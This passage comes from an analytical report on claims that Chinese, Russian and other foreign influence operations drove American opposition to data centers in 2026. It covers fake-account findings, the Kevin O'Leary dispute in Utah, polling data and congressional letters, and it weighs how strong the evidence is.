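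The campaign shows that people in China covertly attacked American technology policy and an American AI company. It adds little evidence for the accusation about data centers, because an attack on tariffs is not an argument against building data centers.

### How far the posts spread

OpenAI rated the reach of the posts on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who now leads its threat investigations, introduced in 2020. The scale has six categories:

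1. The operation stays on one platform and in the community where it began.
2. It spreads to other platforms or to other communities, but not both.
3. It spreads to several platforms and several communities.
4. Mainstream news media pick up its message.
5. Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat it.
6. It prompts a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether readers believed it, so a claim could reach Category Five without persuading anyone. A low rating is more informative, since posts that hardly anyone saw can't have changed many minds.

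OpenAI assigned the lowest rating, Category One, in its discussion of "Tech and Tariffs", where most posts it identified had little or no observable engagement. It did not rate the data center campaign separately. The data center posts it documented were on X, which would also put them in Category One, but OpenAI wrote that the group's output went to several platforms, which could mean Category Two. OpenAI found no "meaningful breakout" beyond the group's own activity.

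Nimmo also told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the operators succeeded in interfering with it, Michigan Public reported.

### The 200 accounts on X

In late August, X announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes most of the statement, in which X described claims about electricity prices and cartoons of data center operators enriching themselves.

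X's findings overlapped with OpenAI's, though they had sounded like a second and much larger discovery. Some of X's screenshots showed posts that OpenAI had already published in June, and Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, called the two findings "very, very clearly connected". Linvill searched a Clemson archive of suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* recounts from a Business Insider story that he found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had apparently suspended the accounts after only a few posts each.

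The announcements by OpenAI and X are largely evidence of one operation. The posts that Linvill found were seven months old when X described them, but Axios used the present tense in its headline, writing that China "is secretly fueling" American anger.

Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said that "no real humans" had seen the posts, which goes a little beyond his evidence. A post without likes or replies may still have had some readers, and a search for one hashtag could easily miss accounts that didn't use it. The remaining 141 or so accounts may have had more readers, although nothing suggests that they did. X counts views but gave no figures for the posts. Far more people have probably heard about the campaign than saw its posts, since X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

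Several prominent people took the announcement as proof that Chinese influence operations were working. Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, wrote that China and other adversaries were running operations to divide Americans and that "it has been working". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that the negative sentiment about data centers "started with China". These accounts can't have started it, because they were posting in January 2026, a month after more than 230 American groups had asked Congress for a moratorium and long after local opponents had begun to block projects.

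The Washington Free Beacon made the more reasonable argument that the accounts might be part of something bigger. If China does this on X, the Free Beacon wrote, it is probably doing the same on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook. Graphika, a social media analysis company, had spent about a year tracking opposition to data centers on platforms including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. According to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek reported in June that the company had found no "organized or scaled influence operations" that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that sporadically mentioned American technology companies. The other was a group of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh. Sadek said Americans were leading the online conversation.

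David Higgins II, the owner of a small news site called the Southern Maryland Chronicle, learned from X's announcement that the fake accounts had been promoting its work. He told the Washington Free Beacon that his site had no relationship with the accounts and had never asked for the promotion.

### Alethea's wider search

Alethea, a Washington company that tracks online threats for corporate clients, looked for activity by Russia and Iran as well as China. The count of about 700 mentions of data centers in state media comes from its *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), first published on July 9. The paper also describes covert operations, but the main ones were Russian.

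The most blatant fabrications came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that publishes fake news stories, and targeted a data center that the American company Firebird is building in Hrazdan, Armenia. An article on a website imitating TechCrunch predicted a magnitude 7.4 earthquake there within 35 days. Another, published under a real journalist's name on an imitation of Gizmodo, claimed that the local power supply couldn't support the site. Alethea presents these articles as part of the same pattern as the American cases, but they are better evidence about Russia's interest in Armenia than about opposition in Virginia or Texas.

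Rybar, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging app Telegram, described data centers in the United States as a burden on ordinary Americans. Alethea notes that Western authorities have linked Rybar to a Russian state-owned conglomerate. Rybar also dismissed OpenAI's June report and called the American opposition "organic". Linvill and Graphika also consider the opposition organic, so sharing a view with a foreign propagandist means little.

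Alethea's Chinese examples were mostly articles that state outlets published under their own names. The main covert example was the Maryland comic strip that OpenAI had already exposed. Alethea did not produce an order from Beijing to run a covert campaign, or any sign that Russia, China and Iran were working together. It does call the campaigns "coordinated", but its method note says it uses that word when it judges that accounts are spreading material in an unnatural pattern.

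Alethea warns that such activity, if left unchecked, could lead to "stalled permits, radicalized opposition" and projects too toxic to finish. Permits have stalled, but the company did not examine whether foreign posts contributed. It told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that suggesting otherwise would be dishonest (*All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, 2026).

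Richards accepts that the posts and accounts are real but objects to how Alethea groups them. Much of the material was accurate American journalism that foreign outlets had translated or reposted. Apparently pro-Russian accounts shared thermal footage that PBS had broadcast, and Chinese outlets repeated concerns about electricity bills that Reuters and the New York Times had reported. Grouping accurate reporting with forged articles makes it look suspect too. Alethea didn't dispute that foreign actors often avoid inventing things, and said they had probably realized they don't need to.

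This is a good criticism of how people count foreign influence, but it doesn't excuse the fake accounts. A reader who sees a true story about electricity prices from a supposed neighbor in Maryland is still deceived about who wants them to read it and why.

### Facebook pages run from abroad

The Bangladeshi pages reached many more people than the Chinese accounts did. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* described "Indiana Life", a page based in Bangladesh with 44,000 followers that repeatedly warns that data centers will harm the state. "Kansas Life", also based in Bangladesh, does the same for Kansas.

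Industry groups gave Axios these pages as examples of what they believe is a campaign by China, its proxies and countries in its sphere of influence. They also cited posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, some of which drew on real American news. The groups admitted that they could not say exactly how many posts came from China or its proxies. None of the accounts in Axios' sample was in China, and a location in Bangladesh is very weak evidence that the Chinese government is involved.

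A simpler explanation is that the operators wanted to make money. 404 Media found hundreds of pages with names like "Life in Texas" and described them as the latest version of a familiar spam business, which uses AI-generated pictures to attract attention and earn money from advertisements and links. Its reporter couldn't find out who ran them. Many listed the same contact address, but nobody there replied.

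The pictures fit this explanation. A typical one shows a message that a farmer has supposedly mowed into a field, refusing to give up an inch to a data center, and the pages publish a version for each state. A page for fans of Alabama football retold the true story of a Kentucky mother and daughter who had turned down $26 million for their farm, but moved them to Alabama. A political campaign would have little reason to make that change, but it could attract clicks from Alabama fans. Sadek likewise told WIRED that the pages may exist only "for monetization purposes".

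Many of the images had thousands of likes, and they may well have made some people angrier about data centers. Alethea argues that one AI-narrated video is unlikely to change opinions, but that a hundred shown in the same zip code could. That is possible, but Alethea has not measured the effect. Facebook's recommendation system also promotes posts that already get reactions, so the pages' success could be a result of public anger as much as a cause of it.

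### The campaign against rare-earth companies

China had attacked Western industrial projects in this way before. In 2022 a network of fake accounts known as Dragonbridge, or Spamouflage, targeted Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. These metals are essential for magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates their production. The network then targeted Appia, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth after announcements of new production in North America. OpenAI says the security company Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute investigated and concluded that the purpose was to damage competitors of China's industry.

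Some of the accounts posed as Texans and claimed that the plants would cause radioactive contamination, cancer and birth defects. They used these invented neighbors to voice fears that residents might really have about a company whose success would hurt China's interests. The data center posts used much the same method but relied more on genuine news.

OpenAI compared the rare-earth campaign with the false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, because both attacked particular companies in industries that Beijing's five-year plans treat as strategic. The rare-earth campaign resembles the data center posts at least as closely, which makes a Chinese motive more believable. But according to Masley, Mandiant found that the rare-earth campaign had limited engagement, and AI has not clearly solved that problem. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that AI had made several influence operations, including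 Spamouflage, faster and larger, while the quality of their material remained low.

### Intent and results

Ari Ben Am and Thomas Crehan of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security institute, see the rare-earth campaign and OpenAI's findings as parts of one policy. In *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), they write that the operators were "working on behalf of Beijing". That claim is stronger than OpenAI's conclusion that one group probably worked for provincial clients and that the other's employer was unknown. They want the US government to impose sanctions on such contractors and the officials who hire them. The government would first have to identify the company, which OpenAI has not done publicly.

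Rosen, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote of a "concerted effort" by Beijing to undermine American AI, but conceded that this campaign seemed to have had little effect. He added that the discovery made Sanders's conduct look "even more reprehensible". But OpenAI reported no contact between the operators and Sanders, and the posts Linvill found appeared three months before the April panel.

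These writers are right that the operators meant to influence Americans. The prompts are unusually good evidence because the users spelled out what they wanted readers to think. That alone does not show that China's leaders have a plan to stop American data centers, and the small scale of the effort counts against a major plan, even if the leaders want to slow American AI. The posts Linvill recovered ran for a few days, and X found only 200 accounts on the subject in a farm of 200,000.

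Linvill had been skeptical since June, when he told Michigan Public that Chinese bots were not posting much about data centers and that state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centers. In his experience, China cares far more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their neighborhoods. His lab, the Media Forensics Hub, does detect Chinese networks, and in 2026 it published a report on the return of one called Green Cicada.

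He also doubts that a government serious about shaping the debate would have used OpenAI's own product to do it, as Masley reports. This argument is weakened by the fact that people with state ties do sometimes use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who sought help with "cyber special operations", including a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI also learned that such operations are supposed to rely on Chinese models that run on the operators' own computers, where no American company can monitor them. OpenAI may therefore be catching only the careless operators.

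### What outsiders could check

OpenAI and the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk, depend on data centers, so both gain if the public comes to see opposition to data centers as a foreign plot. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in the buildout, and advised taking such research "with a pinch of salt", TNW reported. Alethea isn't one of those companies, but its report ends by inviting worried businesses to hire it.

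The claim that the operation failed is easier to believe than the claim that a contractor with government clients ran it. OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate the operation's success but reported that it had failed, and Linvill's search of the X posts independently supports that conclusion. The attribution to the contractor has no independent support.

Researchers used to be able to check much more. According to DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, Twitter, as X was then called, gave outside researchers data from six fake networks in October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company. Twitter had linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran, and all six had targeted that year's midterm elections. Her team counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or about 84 percent, had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. With similar data on the 200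 accounts, outsiders could establish who reacted to them and whether data centers were their main subject or one theme in a larger spam operation.

It would be harder to find out who ordered the posts. Platforms can see internet addresses and log-in patterns that outsiders can't, but DiResta warns that even these don't always show who runs a network or whether the Chinese government directs it. A contract or a client's instructions could show who ordered them. The operators' work reports, which they brought to ChatGPT, might contain a clue, but OpenAI has published only summaries of them.

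## The Utah data center dispute and the sources of local opposition

The Utah dispute was easier for outsiders to examine than the fake accounts because it involved accusations against two named local organizations. In May 2026, Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, said both were acting for China against a data center he wanted to build. Six weeks later, he admitted he had no evidence that China funded either one.

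O'Leary's Stratos Project was to cover about 40,000 acres, or 62 square miles, of Box Elder County, near the Great Salt Lake. Its planned power plants could eventually have generated nine gigawatts, more than all of Utah uses. The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state development agency, approved the project first. The decision then went to three county commissioners, all Republicans, according to WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Kevin O'Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* that on May 4 the commissioners left a packed public meeting where protesters were shouting "Shame!" and voted online to let the project proceed.

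O'Leary first claimed that more than 90 percent of the protesters were paid and bussed in, some from other states. Fortune (2026) noted that he gave no evidence and that the Salt Lake Tribune disputed the claim in its reporting. On May 11, he went on Fox Business and blamed China.

### O'Leary's evidence

He accused Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates, of being "two cells" and "proxies for the Chinese government". He also named people connected with both.

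According to *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026), O'Leary claimed that tens of thousands of comments on his Instagram and X accounts came from the same batch of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. He also said that some of the accounts that posted them had links to Neville Roy Singham. But normally only the platforms can see commenters' IP addresses, so O'Leary needed to explain how his team had obtained them. Even if the comments did come from the same addresses, that wouldn't show who was paying whoever ran the accounts.

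The rest of O'Leary's evidence was financial. In a later interview, he said he had an "irrefutable" Form 990, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the IRS, and would publish it that day. He claimed that money from China had reached the Alliance through Arabella Advisors, an American advocacy network. He had not released the documents when FOX 13, a Salt Lake City television station, published its report. The public version of a charity's return usually omits donors' names, so the Alliance's own filing would have been unlikely to prove that money came from China.

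NPR found from the Alliance's tax records that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade, Michigan Public reported. The group's communications director said O'Leary had claimed it was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. The records show no sign of money on that scale. They don't cover 2026, so a payment that year remains possible, but O'Leary said he was relying on existing tax filings, which wouldn't cover 2026 either.

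Both groups denied the accusation. The Alliance said its money came from Utahns and other small donors, and made a fundraising video that mocked the claim with a hammer and sickle. A senior partner at Elevate said nobody paid the firm for its posts about the project. In KSL's *Utahn responds to Chinese 'proxy' label by data center investor*, she said "everyone was talking about this issue before we even started thinking about it". Readers can check her claim about the timing against the dates on the posts.

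The Alliance later took a leading part in one challenge to the project. On June 3, it and five county residents sued to overturn the approval, arguing that Utah's constitution doesn't allow an unelected agency such powers, according to Alliance for Better Utah's *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA* (2026). The Alliance sued in its own name, three weeks after O'Leary had called it a Chinese proxy.

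### The correction and the lawsuits

O'Leary posted his correction on June 25, and Fox Business apologized on air the next day. O'Leary later confirmed to FOX 13 that he had received a demand letter before posting the correction. KSL NewsRadio reported that State Senator Todd Weiler, who had shared the accusation, wrote, "Oops. I was duped. Sorry everyone."

Despite the apologies, O'Leary withdrew only the claim about Chinese money. He told FOX 13 he still believed that China was spreading misinformation about data centers across the country. That claim is broader and harder to disprove. It also deserves less trust coming from him, because the case he said he had investigated in detail turned out to be unsupported.

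The Alliance, Elevate and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation in federal court on July 15, citing at least ten media appearances. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said it would let him look into the groups' funding. Fox said it had corrected the record on every program involved.

In September O'Leary and Fox asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken the statements as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims*). The defense is awkward because O'Leary had called the accusation "an irrefutable fact" and at least one state senator had believed it. A judge could still accept the argument without deciding whether the accusation was true. Another Utahn filed a similar suit in the fall, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation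 claims*.

### How the project shrank

While he was blaming China, O'Leary also made concessions to his critics. Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate and chairman of MIDA, asked him to cut the project from 40,000 acres to 10,000. In early June O'Leary agreed to a total of 20,000 acres, with buildings on about 10,000 and the rest left as open land or used for solar panels and batteries. News reports therefore describe the new plan as either half or a quarter the size of the original.

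The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over allegations of being called Chinese agents* (2026) pointed out that the change in land area doesn't necessarily mean the project will use less power or water. By October the company had limited the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts, but the long-term total could still reach 9 gigawatts, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*.

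O'Leary himself offered an explanation for the backlash that didn't involve China. He said he had "screwed up" the launch and should have dealt with environmental concerns from the beginning, according to East Idaho News' *Kevin O'Leary admits he 'screwed up' initial rollout of Box Elder County data center* (2026). Water was the residents' main worry. Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026) reported that many paid $15 each to file a comment against moving 1,900 acre-feet of water from a ranch to the project. The fee makes these formal filings more expensive to fake than complaints on Instagram.

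The dispute also hurt local politicians. Adams, who had spent two decades in the legislature, lost the Republican primary in June, as did two commissioners who had voted for the project. Other issues may have contributed to these losses, and Adams had pressed O'Leary to shrink the plan before he lost. Still, Republican primary voters in rural Utah are an unlikely audience for the socialist groups that Singham funds.

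Opponents haven't stopped the project. The county rejected their petition for a November referendum, and they challenged the rejection in court. The commissioners later approved a 180-day moratorium on new data centers, but it exempts Stratos because the state agency controls the site, FOX 13 reported.

### What Americans told pollsters

One failed accusation in Utah doesn't settle how much of the national opposition Chinese influence might explain. Knowing how large the opposition is and when it grew helps answer that question.

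The news outlet Heatmap has the most useful polling because it has asked about a new data center near people's homes four times in the same words. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) gives the results for three of the four rounds. Meyer's *The Backlash to the Boom* (2026) covers the May round, and hi-tech.ua's *Record opposition* gives that round's sample size.

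Gallup asked people in early March about AI data centers in their own area and published the results in May (Washington Examiner, *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, 2026). The Verge Today (2026) gives the sample. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question in the summer. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that the consultancy Milltown Partners got a very different result in May. Particle's *Half of Voters Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data‑Center Construction* gives the sample and dates for the Milltown poll.

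| Poll | When asked | Sample | Data center near home or in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | A few thousand Americans | 43% support, 42% oppose |
| Heatmap | February 2026 | A few thousand Americans | 51% oppose |
| Gallup | Early March 2026 | 1,000 adults | 27% favor, 71% oppose |
| Milltown Partners | May 10–20, 2026 | 6,872 registered voters | 38% support, 34% oppose |
| Heatmap | Late May 2026 | About 4,100 people | 70% oppose |
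| University of Pennsylvania | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% oppose |
| Heatmap | August 8–13, 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% oppose |

Milltown found half as much opposition as Heatmap did in the same month. More than a quarter of Milltown's respondents took neither side, compared with hardly anyone in Gallup's poll, so Milltown may have made it easier to stay neutral. That is probably not the whole reason, because the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* also allowed for undecided respondents but found 65 percent opposed and fewer than 20 percent in favor, among more than 3,200 adults. It asked about a local data center to support AI, and the mention of AI may have made some people more likely to object.

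Because wording affects poll results this much, only polls that repeat the same question can show a trend. In Heatmap's polls, opposition rose by 33 points in a year. In the University of Pennsylvania's polls, it rose by 12 points from February and March to the summer, while broader views of AI stayed stable.

Opposition also depends on how close the site would be and which party people support. A Politico poll about building within three miles of people's homes found that 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33 percent of Donald Trump's were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In Gallup's poll, 75 percent of Democrats and about 63 percent of Republicans were opposed.

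Other polls asked about the country as a whole. In a late August YouGov survey, 24 percent said new data centers were good for the country and 47 percent said they were bad, Axios reported. A poll of 2,585 registered voters from June 1 to 4 asked about the main strategic argument for the buildout. In that poll, 54 percent said data centers weren't worth the strain, while 29 percent said building more was important for national security and competition with China, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026).

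### Votes, cancellations and local motives

Some of this opinion may be shallow. A survey for Climate Power (2026), a group that wants data centers to run on wind and solar power, found that one in five voters had heard nothing about data centers. People's actions are therefore better evidence than their poll responses.

Local opposition led developers to cancel about 25 projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Heatmap. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, spread across 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The places that held votes aren't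 a fair sample of the country, because people usually organize ballot measures where opposition is already strong. But only residents could vote, so bots and activists from elsewhere could affect the results only by persuading them.

The opponents include officials of both parties. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, put the share of data center opposition led by Republicans at 55 percent. Jim Prosser, a Silicon Valley communications consultant, told Axios that if Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop". His conclusion is a little hasty, since propaganda can work on both parties, but agreement across parties does make it hard to blame the left-wing groups that critics usually name.

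Most of the reasons people give are local. Half of the opponents in Gallup's research named the effect on resources such as water and electricity as their top concern. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a Harvard poll in which people cared more about what a data center would do to life in their community than about power bills. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, told Rogelberg that data centers bring communities "really close to zero benefits". He overstates this, since officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, say revenue from data centers has paid for public services and allowed them to lower the property tax rate.

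*Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope*, published by the policy newsletter ChinaTalk, accepts that someone in the Chinese state thought anti-data-center propaganda was a good idea, but argues that AI companies are using China as an excuse for how little they offer their neighbors. It quotes a calculation by the analyst Ben Thompson about the rejected project in DeForest, Wisconsin, a village of about 11,500 people. The data center might have earned its operator $3 billion a year, so paying every resident $10,000 a year would have cost $115 million, or 3.8 percent of revenue. The developer had offered $50 million in total.

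Thompson thinks the village would have accepted. A reader of the newsletter disagreed, saying no such sum would make up for constant noise and a fall in house prices. Companies could test this by making such an offer. If payments won over most opponents, that would suggest they had been weighing local harms against local benefits, although people misled by propaganda might take the money too.

### Timing, place and reach

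Local opponents were blocking projects well before the fake accounts appeared, so those accounts can't have started the opposition, though they could have helped it grow. In Heatmap's polls, opposition rose by 9 points between August 2025 and February 2026, and by about another 19 points by late May. Most of the increase came after January, when the fake accounts on X were posting. That timing fits Chinese influence, but it also fits the effects of Sanders's bill, rising electricity bills and a growing number of proposed sites.

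Most opponents of data centers don't live beside one. Only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of one near their home, although 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one, according to a Pew Research Center figure in Fortune (2026). Most opponents must have formed their opinion from something they read, saw or heard, which could include propaganda as well as ordinary news. But people are most likely to act when a developer proposes a site nearby, as in Box Elder County, where residents had a water permit and a county vote to oppose.

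A better test is to compare opposition across regions. The known operation's posts, as OpenAI described them, focused on prices in PJM's eastern and midwestern grid. If they had much effect, opposition should have risen faster there than in the rest of the country. Utah is outside PJM, and its residents were worried about the Great Salt Lake.

Support for data centers was lower in the United States than in any of the other 14 countries surveyed by the research agency Public First, WIRED reported. The agency's slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), call strong opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". A foreign campaign aimed at the United States could produce that pattern, but so could the fact that the country has far more data centers.

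The biggest problem with the foreign explanation is reach. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so a 33-point rise in opposition means more than 80 million people changed their minds. If the 200 accounts that X found had caused all of it, each would have had to persuade about 400,000 people. If they had caused just 1 percent of it, each would still have had to persuade about 4,000, and most of the posts that researchers recovered got no response at all. Larger operations may exist, but to explain much of the national trend, they would have had to reach tens of millions of people without investigators noticing.

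### Small effects in close votes

A foreign operation could matter without shifting national opinion if it stopped a few important projects, and a handful of people can sometimes decide whether those go ahead. Suppose a town votes 5,015 to 4,985 to ban data centers. If propaganda had persuaded 20 of the people who voted for the ban, it would have decided the result, because the ban would otherwise have lost 4,995 to 5,005. An operation could do this by reaching 2,000 voters and changing the minds of 1 percent of them, and no national poll would detect it.

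This is the best argument for taking even small operations seriously, but it applies only where a decision is close and the propaganda reaches the people making it. The best-known local decisions weren't close. Monterey Park's voters approved their ban by a landslide, and Charlotte's council was unanimous. Box Elder County's commissioners were also unanimous, but in favor of the project. Nobody has shown that the operators of the fake accounts targeted towns with upcoming votes.

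Researchers could test the argument with existing data. They would need a list of proposed data centers, including those that nobody fought, with the date and margin of each decision. Social media companies would have to supply the number of people in each county who saw posts from known foreign accounts, and when they saw them. Researchers could then compare counties with similar projects and electricity prices but different exposure to the posts. If the posts mattered, opposition should have grown more in the heavily exposed counties, and only after the posts appeared. Close votes would be worth examining separately, because a small effect could have changed the outcome.

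Such a study would miss secret payments to local organizers or influencers, which don't appear in a platform's records of who saw a post. To find those payments, investigators would need bank records and messages, which they can usually get only with legal powers.

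## How Congress and the Justice Department took up the claims

Seventeen days after the Bitcoin Policy Institute published its first report, Republicans in Congress began asking agencies with those legal powers to investigate. Between June and September 2026, they sent three letters and held two hearings on foreign influence. By early December, the Justice Department had not announced any charges or registration orders over opposition to data centers or AI safety advocacy, and no official body had published a finding that China was behind either one.

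### The House letter to the FBI

In March, Representative Brett Guthrie said he wasn't sure whether China was behind bad publicity about data centers. By June 4 he was more confident. He and two subcommittee chairmen, John Joyce of Pennsylvania and Bob Latta of Ohio, wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who lead a council that advises the president on science and technology. According to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*, they described evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI and a "coordinated effort" by foreign adversaries to slow it. They asked for a briefing by June 18.

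Their evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future. Portuondo (2026) pointed out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that neither group had established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. The two reports described funding, overlapping messages and shared ideology, so the word "coordinated" overstated the evidence. Guthrie's public statement was inconsistent. He said that entities backed by the Chinese Communist Party "may be attempting" to influence decisions about data centers, then asked who was "bankrolling the disinformation campaign", as if its existence were established.

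The technology trade group TechNet welcomed the request but described it in stronger terms, saying the congressmen had pointed to "compelling evidence" that foreign actors were behind coordinated efforts to generate opposition. Food & Water Watch called the claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to Big Tech and said the opposition came from rising energy bills, water use and pollution.

A reporter asked President Trump that day whether he worried that China was funding a movement against data centers. "No, I'm not worried about it," he said, according to Portuondo, adding that "they do things to us, and we do things to them."

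Neither the committee nor the FBI appears to have said publicly whether the briefing took place. If it did, the public learned nothing from it, though the FBI may have had good reasons to keep the contents secret.

### How the claim changed in Cotton's letter

Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a much more definite accusation on June 10. In a letter to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, copied to the director of the CIA, he asked for a full investigation. Cotton sees classified intelligence, but the letter (Cotton, 2026) has only two footnotes, which cite the Bitcoin Policy Institute's May report and the New York Times's 2023 investigation of Neville Roy Singham. Much of the letter follows the institute's report, by Sam Lyman, but Cotton changed several of its claims.

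| Subject | Lyman's May report | Cotton's letter |
|---|---|---|
| How the parts fit together | Three routes of influence; Lyman leaves open whether they "formally coordinate" | One "network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party" |
| Who pays for Singham's network | Cites an Indian police charge sheet about the network around one news site; calls the payments "judicially identified" | "Various investigations have found" that it is the Chinese government |
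| The $2 billion in donations | Came from six foreign-tied charitable sources | Came from charities "tied to this campaign" |
| The Sanders panel | "Culmination of an influence campaign" | An event where two of four panelists were "Chinese government affiliates" |

The first change matters most. Cotton combined Lyman's three routes into a single network led by the Chinese Communist Party. In his account, Swiss and Danish donors are part of the party's campaign, although neither he nor Lyman cites evidence that the party has ever instructed the donors.

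Lyman presented the Indian police allegation about Singham's money as a court's finding. Cotton then attributed it to several investigations and applied it to Singham's American nonprofits. The Times investigation that Cotton cites did not find that Beijing was paying Singham.

Cotton was more careful than Lyman about the panel. He didn't say that Beijing had arranged it, and "affiliates" is a fair word for Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. But he mentioned the panel directly after the $2 billion in a letter about a Chinese-led network, so readers would probably assume it was one of the network's activities. He also noted that Xue's university, Tsinghua, has defense research laboratories. He didn't mention what either scholar told the audience, though the transcript was already public.

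Cotton's request was more reasonable than his account of the facts. He accepted that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, and Singham's links to a Chinese media company and the party justify asking whether he acts for a foreign government. But Cotton stated as fact much of what he wanted the Justice Department to find out. He complained that nobody in the network faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The lack of charges could mean that prosecutors had neglected the matter or that they had found no crime.

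### Moolenaar's statement and the June hearing

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, responded to OpenAI's findings the same day. His statement, in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), fits the evidence much better than Cotton's letter does. He said there were "legitimate questions about data centers" and that Americans deserved answers. He distinguished openly published articles in state media from the "more disguised methods" of "some elements in China", and didn't claim to know who had ordered the fake accounts. The committee also said the posts had received "no authentic engagement". Moolenaar asked no agency to act but promised that his committee would keep investigating "potential" Chinese influence.

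The committee held a hearing on June 25 about Chinese economic espionage and influence in the states. In his written testimony, *Subnational influence operations and state government responses* (Lucci, 2026), Michael Lucci of State Armor wrote about land near military bases, university research and people who lobby state legislatures against laws aimed at China. He did not discuss AI or data centers, though he had warned about China in an earlier news article on data centers.

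Some of his evidence comes closer to proving Chinese direction than anything Lyman or Cotton offered. He describes a man who opposed most of the 11 bills at a Texas hearing and repeatedly said he was conveying the Chinese government's views. A former American ambassador watched another witness scroll through Chinese government social media for talking points while testifying. In Nebraska, a state senator said the Chinese-owned meat company Smithfield Foods had made "thinly-veiled threats" and might close its operations if the state required foreign agents to register.

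Investigators could follow up each of these leads by asking who sent the witness or who approved the threat. Lucci's other evidence is weaker because he describes a suspicious type of person partly by Chinese nationality, university and scientific job, which would also fit many immigrants with no ties to Beijing. He acknowledges that some Chinese Americans have genuine questions about these bills.

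Lucci also says that American companies often help Beijing in state legislatures, and cites a report that Amazon lobbied against bans on government purchases of Chinese technology. Amazon, one of the biggest builders of data centers, has an obvious commercial reason to oppose limits on what governments can buy. Cotton's approach would still make it easy to count the company as part of a Chinese-led network.

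### The July letter from six House members

Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five Republican colleagues wrote to Blanche on July 21. In their letter, Gooden (2026), they listed state media, activist groups and foreign donations as separate areas that "warrant further scrutiny". They wrote that recent reporting "raises questions" about how far foreign-linked entities "may be shaping" the debate in ways that suit China. They didn't mention Sanders or his panel.

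They were less careful about the Party for Socialism and Liberation, the small American party in Lyman's second report. They described a nationwide influence campaign "being led by" the party, which they called the political arm of Singham's network. Six weeks earlier, Cotton had said the Chinese Communist Party was leading it. Both letters rely on the same institute's work, so the disagreement suggests that no one knew much about who, if anyone, was leading the campaign.

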